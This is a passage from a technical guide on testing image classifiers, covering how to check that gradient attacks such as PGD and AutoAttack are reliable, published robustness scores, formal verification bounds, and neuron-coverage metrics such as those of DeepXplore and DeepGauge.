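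- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds failures where PGD finds none.
- A much larger budget does not raise the attack success rate. Every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one, so the larger budget should expose more failures.
- An unlimited budget does not bring the success rate to 100%, even though the attack could then replace the image with a picture of something else.

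The thermometer results showed one of these signs before anyone broke the defence. Images that fooled a different network lowered the defended network's accuracy to 67%, while the designers' own gradient attack lowered it only to 80%.

Athalye and colleagues caution that the warning signs may not catch every case. The signs also don't measure how large the error is. In Croce and Hein's tests on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, a gradient-free random search reduced accuracy to 88.56%, while the best gradient attack reduced it to 89.75%. A random search beating gradient attacks is one of the warning signs, but the difference here was only about one percentage point. The same search beat every gradient attack on eight of the nine MNIST networks Croce and Hein tested.

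### A saturated loss

PGD can also stall on an ordinary network with no unusual components, if the network is confident enough. Let z be the network's raw scores, p the probabilities it derives from them, and y the correct class. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the input is

(p_y − 1)·∇z_y + Σ p_i·∇z_i, summed over the wrong classes i

As p_y approaches 1 and the other probabilities approach 0, every term in the gradient shrinks. PGD with an ℓ∞ budget uses only the sign of each slope, so a small slope works as well as a large one unless the computer rounds it to zero. If the raw score of the correct class is 200 higher than the others, the other classes have probabilities around 10⁻⁸⁷. Standard 32-bit arithmetic stores these as 0, and the gradient becomes zero.

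Multiplying all of a network's raw scores by 100 does not change its answers, but it can turn entries of the cross-entropy gradient into zeros. Croce and Hein examined a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues in which almost every entry of this gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD achieved little. Dividing the raw scores by a constant before computing the loss restored the gradient and made the attack far more effective. A tester can therefore count the zeros in the gradient, then rerun the attack with rescaled scores or a margin loss.

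### Steps and restarts

Recording the loss at each step helps diagnose a poor step size. A loss that jumps up and down suggests the steps are too large, as in the toy run that alternated between two points without reaching the peak between them. If the loss is still climbing at the end, the steps are too small or too few.

PGD may need more restarts even when the loss curve has levelled off, because the run may have settled on a low local maximum. Counting the new failures that each restart adds is more informative. If the tenth restart still adds several, an eleventh probably would too.

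### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein attributed many inflated scores to attacks that testers had tuned badly or had not varied enough. Their AutoAttack, published in 2020, pools the results of four attacks and has no settings for the tester to tune.

Auto-PGD (APGD) is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, used here with the cross-entropy loss. It starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the allowed region, and adds a quarter of the previous movement to each new one as momentum. A 100-step run has checkpoints after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At a checkpoint, APGD halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss, or if the previous checkpoint left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best point found so far, so it explores the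 region with large steps first and then refines the best point with smaller ones.

**APGD with a rescaled margin.** The second attack uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), where logits are the raw scores:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

If the raw scores are 5, 3 and 1 and the first class is correct, the DLR loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the scores by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5, even though the correct class now leads by 200 and the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the DLR loss and targets the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10.

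The **Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB)** attack looks for the smallest change to the input that produces a wrong answer, instead of the highest loss within a fixed budget. It succeeds if the change it finds is no larger than ε. FAB also uses gradients, and AutoAttack again runs it against nine target classes.

**Square Attack** is a black-box attack that makes random changes to an image and keeps those that help. It uses only the network's output scores, without gradients, so it gives AutoAttack a built-in check for masked gradients. AutoAttack allows it 5,000 tries per image.

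The two APGD attacks together need up to 1,000 gradient evaluations per image, FAB adds up to 900 steps, and Square adds 5,000 tries. Each attack can fail badly when used alone. The table gives the robust accuracies that Croce and Hein reported for CIFAR-10 networks published in 2019 and 2020 by Atzmon, Chan, Pang and Xiao, each with colleagues. The perturbation budgets are 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031.

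| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Chan | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| Pang | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Xiao | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

Targeted DLR was the most dependable of the four attacks. It never left a network's accuracy more than 12 points above what the best attack left. The choice of loss mattered more than the automatic step size. Across 43 networks, APGD with cross-entropy left an average accuracy of 54.00%, less than a point below the best fixed-step PGD. Switching APGD to untargeted DLR lowered the average to 48.53%.

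Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic networks and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for 48 of them. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight of those. Some of the original figures came from part of the test set, which could explain small differences but probably not drops that large. For the remaining network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the original result, which had taken 180 restarts of 200 steps each. A version that averages gradients also lowered all nine scores for randomised defences, seven of them by more than 10 points.

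### RobustBench and the scores in 2026

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to re-test published networks under fixed budgets. It excludes networks that have zero gradients, use randomness, or run an optimisation loop while classifying an image. These features correspond closely to the three types of obfuscated gradient, and Croce and colleagues argue that no standard attack is reliable for networks that have them. A tester whose network has one of these features therefore cannot rely on AutoAttack alone.

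*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the leaderboard's current standard tool. However, *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 robust CIFAR-10 networks on the leaderboard's main ℓ∞ list, all published between 2018 and 2024.

In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench correctly classified 93.68% of the original images and 73.71% under attack at ε = 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists it first. The network's remaining errors included many images that no longer fitted their labels, so some of those errors are not failures of the network. On CIFAR-100, the best accuracy under attack on RobustBench was 42.66% at the same ε.

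AutoAttack can be wrong even about networks that meet the entry rules. MeanSparse is an operator that testers can add to a trained network to flatten small variations in its internal values. Under AutoAttack, it appeared to improve three leading networks. The leaderboard also gives results for a version of APGD that uses BPDA to get past the operator:

| Network | Without MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, APGD and BPDA |
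|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

All three apparent gains turned into small losses, probably because a flattened value has no slope, as with the rounded inputs of the toy network. AutoAttack prints a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks, but RobustBench marks none of the MeanSparse entries as potentially unreliable. The warning did work for the Xiao network, where running Square Attack with thirty restarts instead of one lowered accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

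An adaptive attack is one designed for a particular network, like the BPDA version above. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists adaptive attacks, varied attacks and convergence checks among the recommendations of Carlini and colleagues. AutoAttack provides varied attacks and some automatic control of convergence, but the tester still has to design the adaptive attack.

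Researchers often shorten the procedure to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* left out FAB and used a quarter of the test images, and its scores were about half a point above the leaderboard's. Smaller samples bring larger errors. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues on 50 images, a network kept 58% accuracy under ordinary PGD, 54% under APGD with cross-entropy, and 52% once they added DLR, drops of only two images and one image. The same network scores 59.53% on the full test set under the complete AutoAttack, so the 50 images were harder than average.

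AutoAttack may also be more elaborate than necessary. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports matching AutoAttack's estimates with BETA, a method that directly maximises the margin of a wrong class over the right one. BETA uses a standard optimiser and needs neither restarts nor adaptive step sizes. This fits the evidence that a poor loss weakens an attack more than a poor step size does.

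### What the path of an attack reveals

PGD testers usually record only whether an attack succeeded. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, examined whether the steps along the way also indicate how robust a network is. The study used one small network design on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of greyscale pictures of clothing. One version had ordinary training, and two had adversarial training with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Robust accuracy came from 20-step PGD with three restarts on 10,000 images:

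| Training | Original images | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

For each network, Durgule then recorded one PGD run on each of 3,000 correctly classified images, measuring the loss at each step, the first step at which the network's answer was wrong, and the cosine similarity between successive gradients. Cosine similarity is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

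Durgule concludes from two adversarially trained networks that loss curves do not reliably reveal robustness, but the comparison does not support this because it sets losses from attacks at ε = 0.1 against robust accuracies at ε = 0.2. The networks had similar loss curves, with average final losses of 0.388 and 0.440, while their accuracies at ε = 0.2 differed by nearly 60 points. At ε = 0.1, the accuracies differ by only 2.3 points, so one would expect similar loss curves.

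At the first step, the average cosine similarity of the gradients was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2, although the two had similar robust accuracy at the attack's budget. Gradient steadiness is therefore a poor measure of robustness, at least for this design.

Durgule found that the step at which an image first failed separated the networks best. The ordinary network usually failed after one step, while many images survived all 20 steps on the network trained at 0.2. But this measure partly repeats robust accuracy, which counts the images that survive every step. Based on the accuracies in the table, roughly 85% of correctly classified images should survive at ε = 0.1 on one adversarially trained network and 89% on the other, so those two differ only modestly.

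A PGD score is still an upper bound on true robust accuracy. The study did not run AutoAttack or any other stronger attack, so it cannot show whether an unusual path predicts failures that PGD missed. However, if many images first fail in the last few steps, the attack probably stopped too early.

### Proofs and the lower bound

Formal verification can prove that an input has no failures within the budget, which attacks cannot do. The share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and verified is a lower bound on true robust accuracy.

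The simplest method, interval arithmetic, replaces each input value with the range it can take and carries the ranges through the network. For the toy seed (0.5, 0.5) and ε = 0.04, both inputs lie between 0.46 and 0.54. Then h1 is at least 0.01, h2 is 0 and h3 is at most 0.14, so the margin m is at least 0.15 + 0.02 − 0.14 = 0.03. Since m is positive throughout the region, the output is always class A and no attack can succeed there.

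Interval arithmetic takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, but its ranges are often too wide. Suppose two neurons both equal x1, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic allows anything from −2ε to 2ε because it treats the neurons as independent. These errors grow from layer to layer, so in a deep network the final range may include wrong answers that no real input produces. The proof fails in that case, even if the network is robust at the input being checked.

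Exact methods avoid the slack by considering which ReLU neurons are on and which are off. Once that pattern is fixed, the network is linear and its worst case is easy to compute. But 30 neurons that could be either on or off allow more than a billion patterns. Good solvers rule out many patterns at once, but computing exact robust accuracy is still NP-hard, even for networks with a single hidden layer, and Croce and colleagues note that exact approaches do not scale to large networks. Their leaderboard ranks networks by upper bounds alone, because proven lower bounds often fall far below the true robust accuracy, especially for networks that were not trained with such bounds in mind.

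Training a network for verification tightens the bounds but usually lowers accuracy. RobustBench lists a five-layer CIFAR-10 network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points. The network classifies only 44.73% of the original images correctly. The leading network is more than twice as accurate, both on the original images and under attack, but the leaderboard gives no lower bound for it.

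### Checks before reporting a PGD baseline

The following order puts inexpensive checks first, so that a broken attack comes to light before a long run.

1. Reload the saved adversarial inputs and confirm that each is within ε of its seed, has valid values and still produces a wrong answer.
2. Compute the gradient twice on a few dozen seeds. Look for zeros, extreme sizes, and signs that differ between the two runs.
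3. Run PGD with an unlimited budget. If the success rate is below 100%, repair the attack before going on.
4. Run PGD at several smaller budgets and confirm that the success rate rises with ε.
5. Run FGSM and random sampling on the same seeds. Investigate any seed on which either one succeeds and PGD does not.
6. Repeat PGD with a margin loss or DLR, and with several target classes.
7. Vary the step size, then double the steps and the restarts until the robust accuracy stops falling.
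8. Run the complete AutoAttack, and note whether Square Attack finds failures that the gradient attacks missed.
9. If the network rounds, randomises, flattens or repeatedly processes its inputs or internal values, design an adaptive attack with BPDA or EOT, even if AutoAttack gives no warning.
10. Count an input as robust only if it survived every attack. Report the result with the norm, ε, loss, step size, steps, restarts and number of test inputs, and add a proven lower bound if the network is small enough to verify.

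## Measuring neuron coverage

Measuring neuron coverage requires only one run of the network per test input and access to its neurons' outputs. It doesn't require labels, gradients or an attack. The settings are the difficult part. Two teams measured the same network design on the same test images at the same threshold, but published scores more than 30 percentage points apart.

### From neuron outputs to a score

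The procedure is:

1. Decide which of the network's units count as neurons.
2. Run the network on each test input and record the output of every neuron.
3. If layers produce outputs in different ranges, rescale them within each layer.
4. Mark a neuron as activated by an input if its output exceeds a threshold t.
5. Take the union over the test set: a neuron is covered once any input has activated it.
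6. Divide the number of covered neurons by the total number of neurons.

For a test set T and a set of neurons N, with out(n, x) for the output of neuron n on input x, neuron coverage is

NC(T, t) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|

Adding an input can never lower the neuron coverage score. A neuron counts the same whether one input activates it or every input does. For this reason, DNNCov, the measuring tool described in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022), also records how many inputs cover each neuron.

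Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in 2017 with a correct definition in words but a misprint in the formula, which has ∀ ("for all") instead of ∃ ("there exists"). Under the printed formula, adding inputs could never raise the score. The toy inputs (0.5, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.5) together cover the whole network, but the formula would give them a score of one third, because only h3 is active on both. *CAGFuzz* (2019) and *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) both reprint the "for all" version. *TensorFuzz* (2018) and *Identifying phase transitions in physical systems with neural networks* (2024) state the rule correctly, and the latter also warns that definitions differ slightly across the literature.

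*Fuzzing the brain* (2025) counts a neuron as activated if its output is greater than or equal to the threshold. With a threshold of 0, this rule would give every ReLU network 100% coverage from any single input, because ReLU outputs are never negative.

The toy network shows what raises the score. The table uses a threshold of 0 and two inputs from the earlier attacks: the failure PGD found, and the harmless point where FGSM landed after stepping over the class B wedge.

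| Input | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output | Coverage together with the seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), the seed | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 | A, correct | 2 of 3 |
| (0.5, 0.7) | 0.05 | 0 | 0.3 | B, wrong | 2 of 3 |
| (0.3, 0.7) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.3 | A, correct | 3 of 3 |

A tester who kept only the inputs that raise coverage would discard the failure and keep the harmless input, because the failure activates the same neurons as the seed. The stronger response of h3 pushes the output over the boundary, but a yes-or-no count doesn't measure the strength of a response. No threshold makes the failure add more coverage than the harmless input. At 0.2, for example, the seed covers nothing, and the failure and the harmless input both cover h3.

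### Units, scales and thresholds

Papers differ in which units they count. Pei and colleagues list a malware detector with two hidden layers of 200 neurons as having 402 neurons, so they included its two outputs. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and Kroening, 2018) counts only hidden neurons. Output units that hold probabilities are always above 0, so any input covers them when the threshold is 0. Pei and colleagues also report how quickly their generated inputs reached 100% coverage, but for the image and driving networks that 100% excludes the fully connected layers, which they left out because some neurons there were very hard to activate.

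It is harder to decide what counts as a neuron in convolutional layers, which most image classifiers use. Such a layer moves a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes one output at each position. These outputs form a feature map. *Feature Map Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a feature map as a set of neurons, which suggests counting each position as a neuron. *DeepTest* (2017), a study of self-driving networks, treats the whole map as one neuron and compares its average output with the threshold. Guo and colleagues describe another rule, filter coverage, which counts a filter as activated if more than half of its outputs are positive.

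These rules can disagree about the same map. For example, suppose a map has four positions with outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the threshold is 0.2. The map is activated under the averaging rule because its average output is 0.25, but not under filter coverage, because only a quarter of its outputs are positive. Counting positions separately gives one activated neuron out of four. If the outputs are instead 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the map is activated under filter coverage but not under the averaging rule.

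The choice between counting feature maps and counting positions also changes how much each layer affects the coverage score. A 5 × 5 filter moved over a 28 × 28 image produces 24 × 24 = 576 outputs. Pei and colleagues list only 52 neurons for LeNet-1, a small classifier of handwritten digits, so they must have counted one neuron per feature map. If they had counted positions, the early convolutional layers would have dominated the score.

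For recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, *DeepTest* counts each neuron separately at every time step, so the number of neurons counted grows with the length of the sequence.

Scaling has less obvious effects. Where layers had different output ranges, Pei and colleagues replaced each output by

(out − min) / (max − min)

where min and max are the lowest and highest outputs in the same layer. At the toy seed, the outputs 0.05, 0 and 0.1 become 0.5, 0 and 1. At the failure, 0.05, 0 and 0.3 become about 0.17, 0 and 1. The raw output of h1 is 0.05 both times, but with a threshold of 0.25 the seed activates h1 and the failure does not, because h3 has grown.

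After this scaling, the strongest neuron in a layer always has the value 1, so every input activates at least one neuron per layer at any threshold below 1. The weakest neuron always has the value 0, even if its raw output was well above 0. The score now depends on each neuron's output relative to the others in its layer, so a test set can leave a neuron uncovered despite its strong output because other neurons in the layer have stronger outputs.

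*FakeSpotter* (2019), which uses neuron activations to detect computer-generated faces, calls a single threshold for all layers "too rough". It sets each layer's threshold to the average output of that layer's neurons on training inputs. Layers therefore do not have to be compared on a common scale, and whether a neuron counts as activated does not depend on how other neurons in its layer respond to the same input.

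The threshold usually has the largest effect on coverage. Usman and colleagues measured the coverage of five networks on their standard test sets: three LeNets that classify handwritten digits, a ResNet20 that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, and TinyTaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position relative to a runway's centre line.

| Threshold | LeNet-1 | LeNet-4 | LeNet-5 | ResNet20 | TinyTaxiNet |
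|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90.58% | 96.12% | 100% | 67.65% |
| 0.2 | 61.90% | 76.09% | 85.66% | 100% | 67.65% |
| 0.5 | 30.95% | 63.77% | 74.03% | 99.16% | 61.76% |
| 0.75 | 23.81% | 59.42% | 67.05% | 13.99% | 52.94% |

Coverage must fall or stay level as the threshold rises, but the ranking of the networks also changes. ResNet20 has the highest coverage at 0.5 and the lowest at 0.75. The choice of threshold can therefore change which of two networks appears better tested.

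Guo and colleagues give 0.5 and 0.75 as typical thresholds. Pei and colleagues used 0.75 to compare neuron coverage with code coverage, 0.25 in an experiment on the diversity of generated inputs, and 0 in their main search for failures. A threshold of 0 separates ReLU neurons that are on from those that are off. It would not distinguish between neurons that use the sigmoid, an older activation function whose output always lies between 0 and 1, because they would all count as activated on every input.

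### DeepXplore's measurements and how fast the score fills up

Pei and colleagues ran ten randomly chosen test inputs through each of 15 networks, three per data set, with a threshold of 0.75. Code coverage was 100% every time. Neuron coverage was much lower:

| Data | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 32.7% | 33.1% | 25.7% |
| ImageNet photographs | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
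| Driving images | 2.5% | 3.1% | 3.9% |
| PDF files (malware detection) | 19.8% | 17.3% | 17.3% |
| Android apps (malware detection) | 16.8% | 10.0% | 28.6% |

DeepXplore concludes that neuron coverage is a significantly better measure of a test set's thoroughness than code coverage. Its table shows only that neuron coverage depends more on the input. Code coverage hardly changes with the input, so nearly any measure that does would look better in this comparison.

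The neuron coverage reached by a complete test set can differ greatly between tasks. All 10,000 MNIST test images together reached 57.7% coverage on LeNet-1, 76.4% on LeNet-4 and 83.6% on LeNet-5, while the complete PDF test set reached 100%.

A further experiment gives better evidence that coverage increases with variety in the inputs. Pei and colleagues ran 200 pairs of digit images through LeNet-5, which has 268 neurons by their count. Each image activated about 84 neurons. Pairs showing the same digit shared 74.2 activated neurons on average, and pairs showing different digits shared 45.9. A same-digit pair therefore covers about 94 neurons and a mixed pair about 121. Sets of images with more kinds of digit should have higher coverage, at least while many neurons remain uncovered.

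Neuron coverage often saturates at low thresholds. Sun and colleagues found that a few training inputs were enough for 100% neuron coverage and judged the criterion too coarse. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (Sekhon, 2019) cites their work for the finding that 25 random inputs reach close to 100%, a figure other papers have repeated. According to *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization* (2019), the inputs were 25 random MNIST images, and any neuron that an image did not activate was given a random value between 0 and 0.1. Without those random values, the images may have covered fewer neurons.

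Other measurements support the same conclusion without this complication. Sekhon covered all of LeNet-1's neurons at a threshold of 0 with just two inputs, both produced by DeepXplore's search, and notes that most inputs activate all of them. Usman and colleagues found that a tenth of the MNIST test set was enough to match the whole set's neuron coverage on LeNet-5. On another digit classifier, 800 images of a single digit gave 100% coverage at a threshold of 0, so adding the other nine digits could not raise the score.

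Sekhon reports that ten random inputs give an average coverage of 30.5% on the three LeNets at a threshold of 0. That threshold is probably wrong, because LeNet-1 reaches full coverage after two inputs. The 30.5% is also exactly the average of the three MNIST figures in the table above, which Pei and colleagues obtained at a threshold of 0.75.

Published scores are hard to compare even when the threshold matches. For the full MNIST test set at a threshold of 0.75, Pei and colleagues report 57.7% coverage on LeNet-1, and Usman and colleagues report 23.81%. Usman and colleagues' scores for this network correspond to 42, 26, 13 and 10 covered neurons out of 42, while Pei and colleagues counted 52 neurons in total. Usman and colleagues may have left out a layer with one neuron for each digit. That cannot explain the whole gap, because even if all ten extra neurons had been covered, Pei and colleagues'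 test would still have covered 20 of the other 42, twice as many as Usman and colleagues' test. Differences in scaling and training may account for some of the rest. Pei and colleagues' network classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and Usman and colleagues' network only 90.6%.

A low score also doesn't necessarily mean the testing was poor. TinyTaxiNet's 67.65% corresponds to 23 of 34 neurons, and the other 11 stayed at or below 0 on all 7,386 test images. Usman and colleagues note that a neuron may be uncovered because the test set missed it or because the network doesn't need it. Running the training images through the same tool helps to distinguish these cases. If a neuron stays at or below 0 on those images too, 100% coverage may be impossible with any realistic test set.

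### The finer criteria of DeepGauge

Guo and colleagues list 48 criteria for measuring coverage inside feedforward networks, in which signals pass from layer to layer without loops. Many are designed to capture information that a single threshold discards. For example, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) bases NeuraL Coverage on the distribution of a whole layer's outputs. The most widely reused criteria come from *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018). *Fuzzing the brain* still applied four of them in December 2025.

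DeepGauge starts by running the training set through the network and recording each neuron n's lowest output, low_n, and highest output, high_n. Ma and colleagues call the range between them the neuron's major function region, and everything outside it the corner-case region.

K-multisection neuron coverage divides each neuron's training range into k equal sections and measures the share of sections that test inputs reach:

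KMNC = (sections reached, summed over all neurons) / (k × |N|)

Suppose h3 in the toy network ranged from 0 to 0.28 during training, and k is 4, so each section is 0.07 wide. The seed's value of 0.1 falls in the second section. The failure's value of 0.3 is outside the range, so it falls in none of them.

Neuron boundary coverage counts such values. Each neuron has two corner regions, one below low_n and one above high_n, and the score is the share of these regions that the test set reaches:

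NBC = (neurons pushed above high_n + neurons pushed below low_n) / (2 × |N|)

Strong neuron activation coverage uses only the upper regions:

SNAC = (neurons pushed above high_n) / |N|

If h1 and h2 stay within their training ranges, the toy failure reaches one corner region. Boundary coverage is then 1/6 and strong activation coverage is 1/3, while the seed alone gives 0 for both. So both criteria respond to the failure, unlike plain neuron coverage. But the harmless input (0.3, 0.7) also gives h3 the value 0.3 and gets the same scores, so an unusually strong activation doesn't show that the output is wrong.

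Boundary coverage cannot reach 100% on many networks. If a ReLU neuron output 0 on any training input, its low_n is 0, and no input can push it lower. Ma and colleagues' results for VGG-19, a large ImageNet classifier, are consistent with this. The test images reached 4.6% of the upper regions, but the boundary coverage of 2.8% implies that they reached only about 1% of the lower ones.

Top-k neuron coverage compares neurons within a layer and needs no training ranges. It is the share of neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer for at least one input:

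TKNC = |neurons in the top k of their layer for at least one x ∈ T| / |N|

In the toy network, h3 is the most active neuron at the seed, at the failure and at (0.3, 0.7), so top-1 coverage stays at one third. Adding (0.3, 0.5), where h2's activation is 0.15 and h3's is 0.1, raises it to two thirds. k must be small compared with the number of neurons in each layer, because any input covers every neuron in a layer with k or fewer. On LeNet-1, top-k coverage for the MNIST test set was 61.5% for k = 1, 86.5% for k = 2 and 92.3% for k = 3.

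Ma and colleagues also count distinct top-k neuron patterns, and report the count rather than a percentage. A pattern is the combination of top-k neurons across all layers for one input.

Some of these scores depend heavily on the size of the test set. An input gives each neuron one value, so it can reach at most one section per neuron, and the k-multisection coverage of a test set T cannot exceed |T|/k. Ma and colleagues used 5,000 ImageNet images with k = 10,000, which caps the score at 50%. VGG-19 reached 13.5%. When they added 5,000 images attacked with FGSM, the score rose to 18.8%, but the larger set also raised the cap to 100%, and adding 5,000 ordinary photographs instead would probably also have raised the score. The 5,000 original images produced 4,999 distinct top-1 patterns on VGG-19, almost one per image, so the pattern count reflects little more than the number of images. Under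 either measure, two test sets must be the same size to be compared fairly.

Coverage of the corner regions depends just as much on where the tester sets their edges. On LeNet-1, Ma and colleagues measured 43.3% boundary coverage for the ordinary MNIST test set. Moving both edges outwards by one standard deviation of each neuron's training outputs cut this to 8.7%. On LeNet-4, the same change cut coverage from 9.1% to 0.3%.

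Ma and colleagues expected data resembling the training set to enter the corner regions only rarely, but they measured 43.3%. Usman and colleagues measured 0.87% with the same test set and network design. Different weights could account for some of this, but a fiftyfold gap suggests that the two teams processed images or recorded ranges differently. An easy way to catch such mistakes is to run the training set through the finished tool. Boundary coverage must then be exactly 0, since no training output can lie outside a range computed from the same outputs.

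### Criteria for pairs of neurons

Except for patterns, all the scores so far measure neurons one at a time or, at most, rank them within a layer. Sun and colleagues wanted a criterion that tests how neurons in one layer affect neurons in the next. They based it on modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which NASA developed for safety-critical software and which avionics guidance recommends.

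In their example, a program makes the decision

((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4)

The expression has three conditions, a > 3, b = 0 and c ≠ 4. Simple decision coverage requires tests to make the whole expression true at least once and false at least once. MC/DC also requires tests to show that each condition can independently affect the result. For instance, when a > 3 is true and b = 0 is false, changing c ≠ 4 from true to false changes the result.

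Sun and colleagues treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Coverage applies to a pair of neurons, one condition and one decision, and covering a pair takes two test inputs. A neuron changes sign between two inputs if it is on for one and off for the other. It changes value if its sign stays the same but its size changes by more than a chosen amount. Pairing either kind of change in the condition with either kind in the decision gives four criteria. The examples below use h3 as the condition and the toy network's margin m, whose sign gives the class, as the decision.

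| Criterion | Condition neuron | Decision neuron | Example inputs | Change in h3 | Change in m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign | changes sign | changes sign | (0.5, 0.35) and (0.5, 0.7) | 0 to 0.3 | 0.25 to −0.05 |
| Value-sign | changes value | changes sign | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.7) | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.15 to −0.05 |
| Sign-value | changes sign | changes value | (0.5, 0.35) and (0.5, 0.55) | 0 to 0.15 | 0.25 to 0.10 |
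| Value-value | changes value | changes value | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.63) | 0.1 to 0.23 | 0.15 to 0.02 |

In every case the other neurons in the condition's layer must keep their signs, so that the effect can be traced to the condition. For value-sign and value-value coverage, their sizes can still vary, so the attribution is looser than in MC/DC. The tester decides how large a change of value must be. In their MNIST experiments, Sun and colleagues required the decision's value to change at least twofold for sign-value coverage and fivefold for value-value coverage, and acknowledged that these choices were experimental.

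The value-sign row consists of the seed and the failure that PGD found. These two inputs added nothing to neuron coverage, but they count toward value-sign coverage because the class changed while every hidden neuron kept its sign. The seed and the harmless input (0.3, 0.7) do not cover this pair of neurons under any of the four criteria, because both h1 and h2 change sign between them.

Sun and colleagues prove that neuron coverage is weaker than their criteria, meaning that any test set with less than 100% neuron coverage also falls short of 100% on each of their criteria. To prove this for sign-sign coverage, suppose that some hidden neuron stays off for every input in the test set. Its sign never changes, so no two inputs can cover a pair in which it is the decision neuron. Sign-sign coverage is therefore also below 100%.

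Full neuron coverage does not guarantee sign-sign coverage. In the toy network, the inputs (0.5, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.5) give full neuron coverage, but m is positive for both, so they give no sign-sign coverage of the pairs that end in m. Some of the proofs for criteria that involve changes of value need a suitable definition of a large enough change. Sun and colleagues also show that neuron coverage is weaker than k-multisection coverage, provided no neuron was constantly 0 in training.

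These proofs assume a threshold of 0. A test set can switch every neuron on and off without raising any activation above 0.75, so complete sign-sign coverage does not guarantee any neuron coverage at that threshold. The ordering also applies only to complete coverage. Of two incomplete test sets, the one with more sign-sign coverage does not necessarily have more neuron coverage or contain more failures.

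Complete sign-sign coverage is hard to reach with ordinary data. Usman and colleagues applied it to groups of neurons and got 5.77% on LeNet-1 and 10.62% on LeNet-5 from the full MNIST test set. Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0 was 100% and 96.12% on the same data. Smaller sets of 800 or 1,000 ordinary images had 0% sign-sign coverage, regardless of how many different digits they contained. Sign-sign coverage can therefore fail to distinguish test sets because they all score 0%, whereas plain neuron coverage fails because they all score near 100%.

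Sun and colleagues got much higher scores, between 86.7% and 100% on ten small digit classifiers, by computing inputs specifically to cover each pair. This takes a lot of computation because there are so many pairs. One of the ten classifiers has 378 hidden neurons in five layers, and 22,852 pairs between those layers alone. To reduce the computation, Sun and colleagues tried keeping only the ten conditions with the largest weights for each decision neuron, and the coverage was about the same.

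## Generating and selecting test inputs by coverage

Testers also use coverage to build test sets, either by generating new inputs that raise the coverage score or by choosing inputs from an existing pool.

### DeepXplore's search for disagreement

DeepXplore both generates test inputs and measures their coverage. It searches for inputs on which networks built for the same task disagree, so its seed inputs need no labels. The networks must all assign a seed the same class, but DeepXplore doesn't check that the class is correct.

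Pei and colleagues set out the procedure in these steps:

1. Take the next seed x, and pick one of the networks, j, at random.
2. Pick a neuron n that no saved test input has activated so far.
3. Compute the gradient of the objective below with respect to x.
4. Adjust the gradient so that the next step gives a realistic input.
5. Add the gradient, multiplied by a step size s, to x.
6. If network j now gives a different class from the others, save x, record the neurons it activated and go on to the next seed. Otherwise return to instruction 2.

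The search cycles through the seeds until coverage reaches a target. Its objective is

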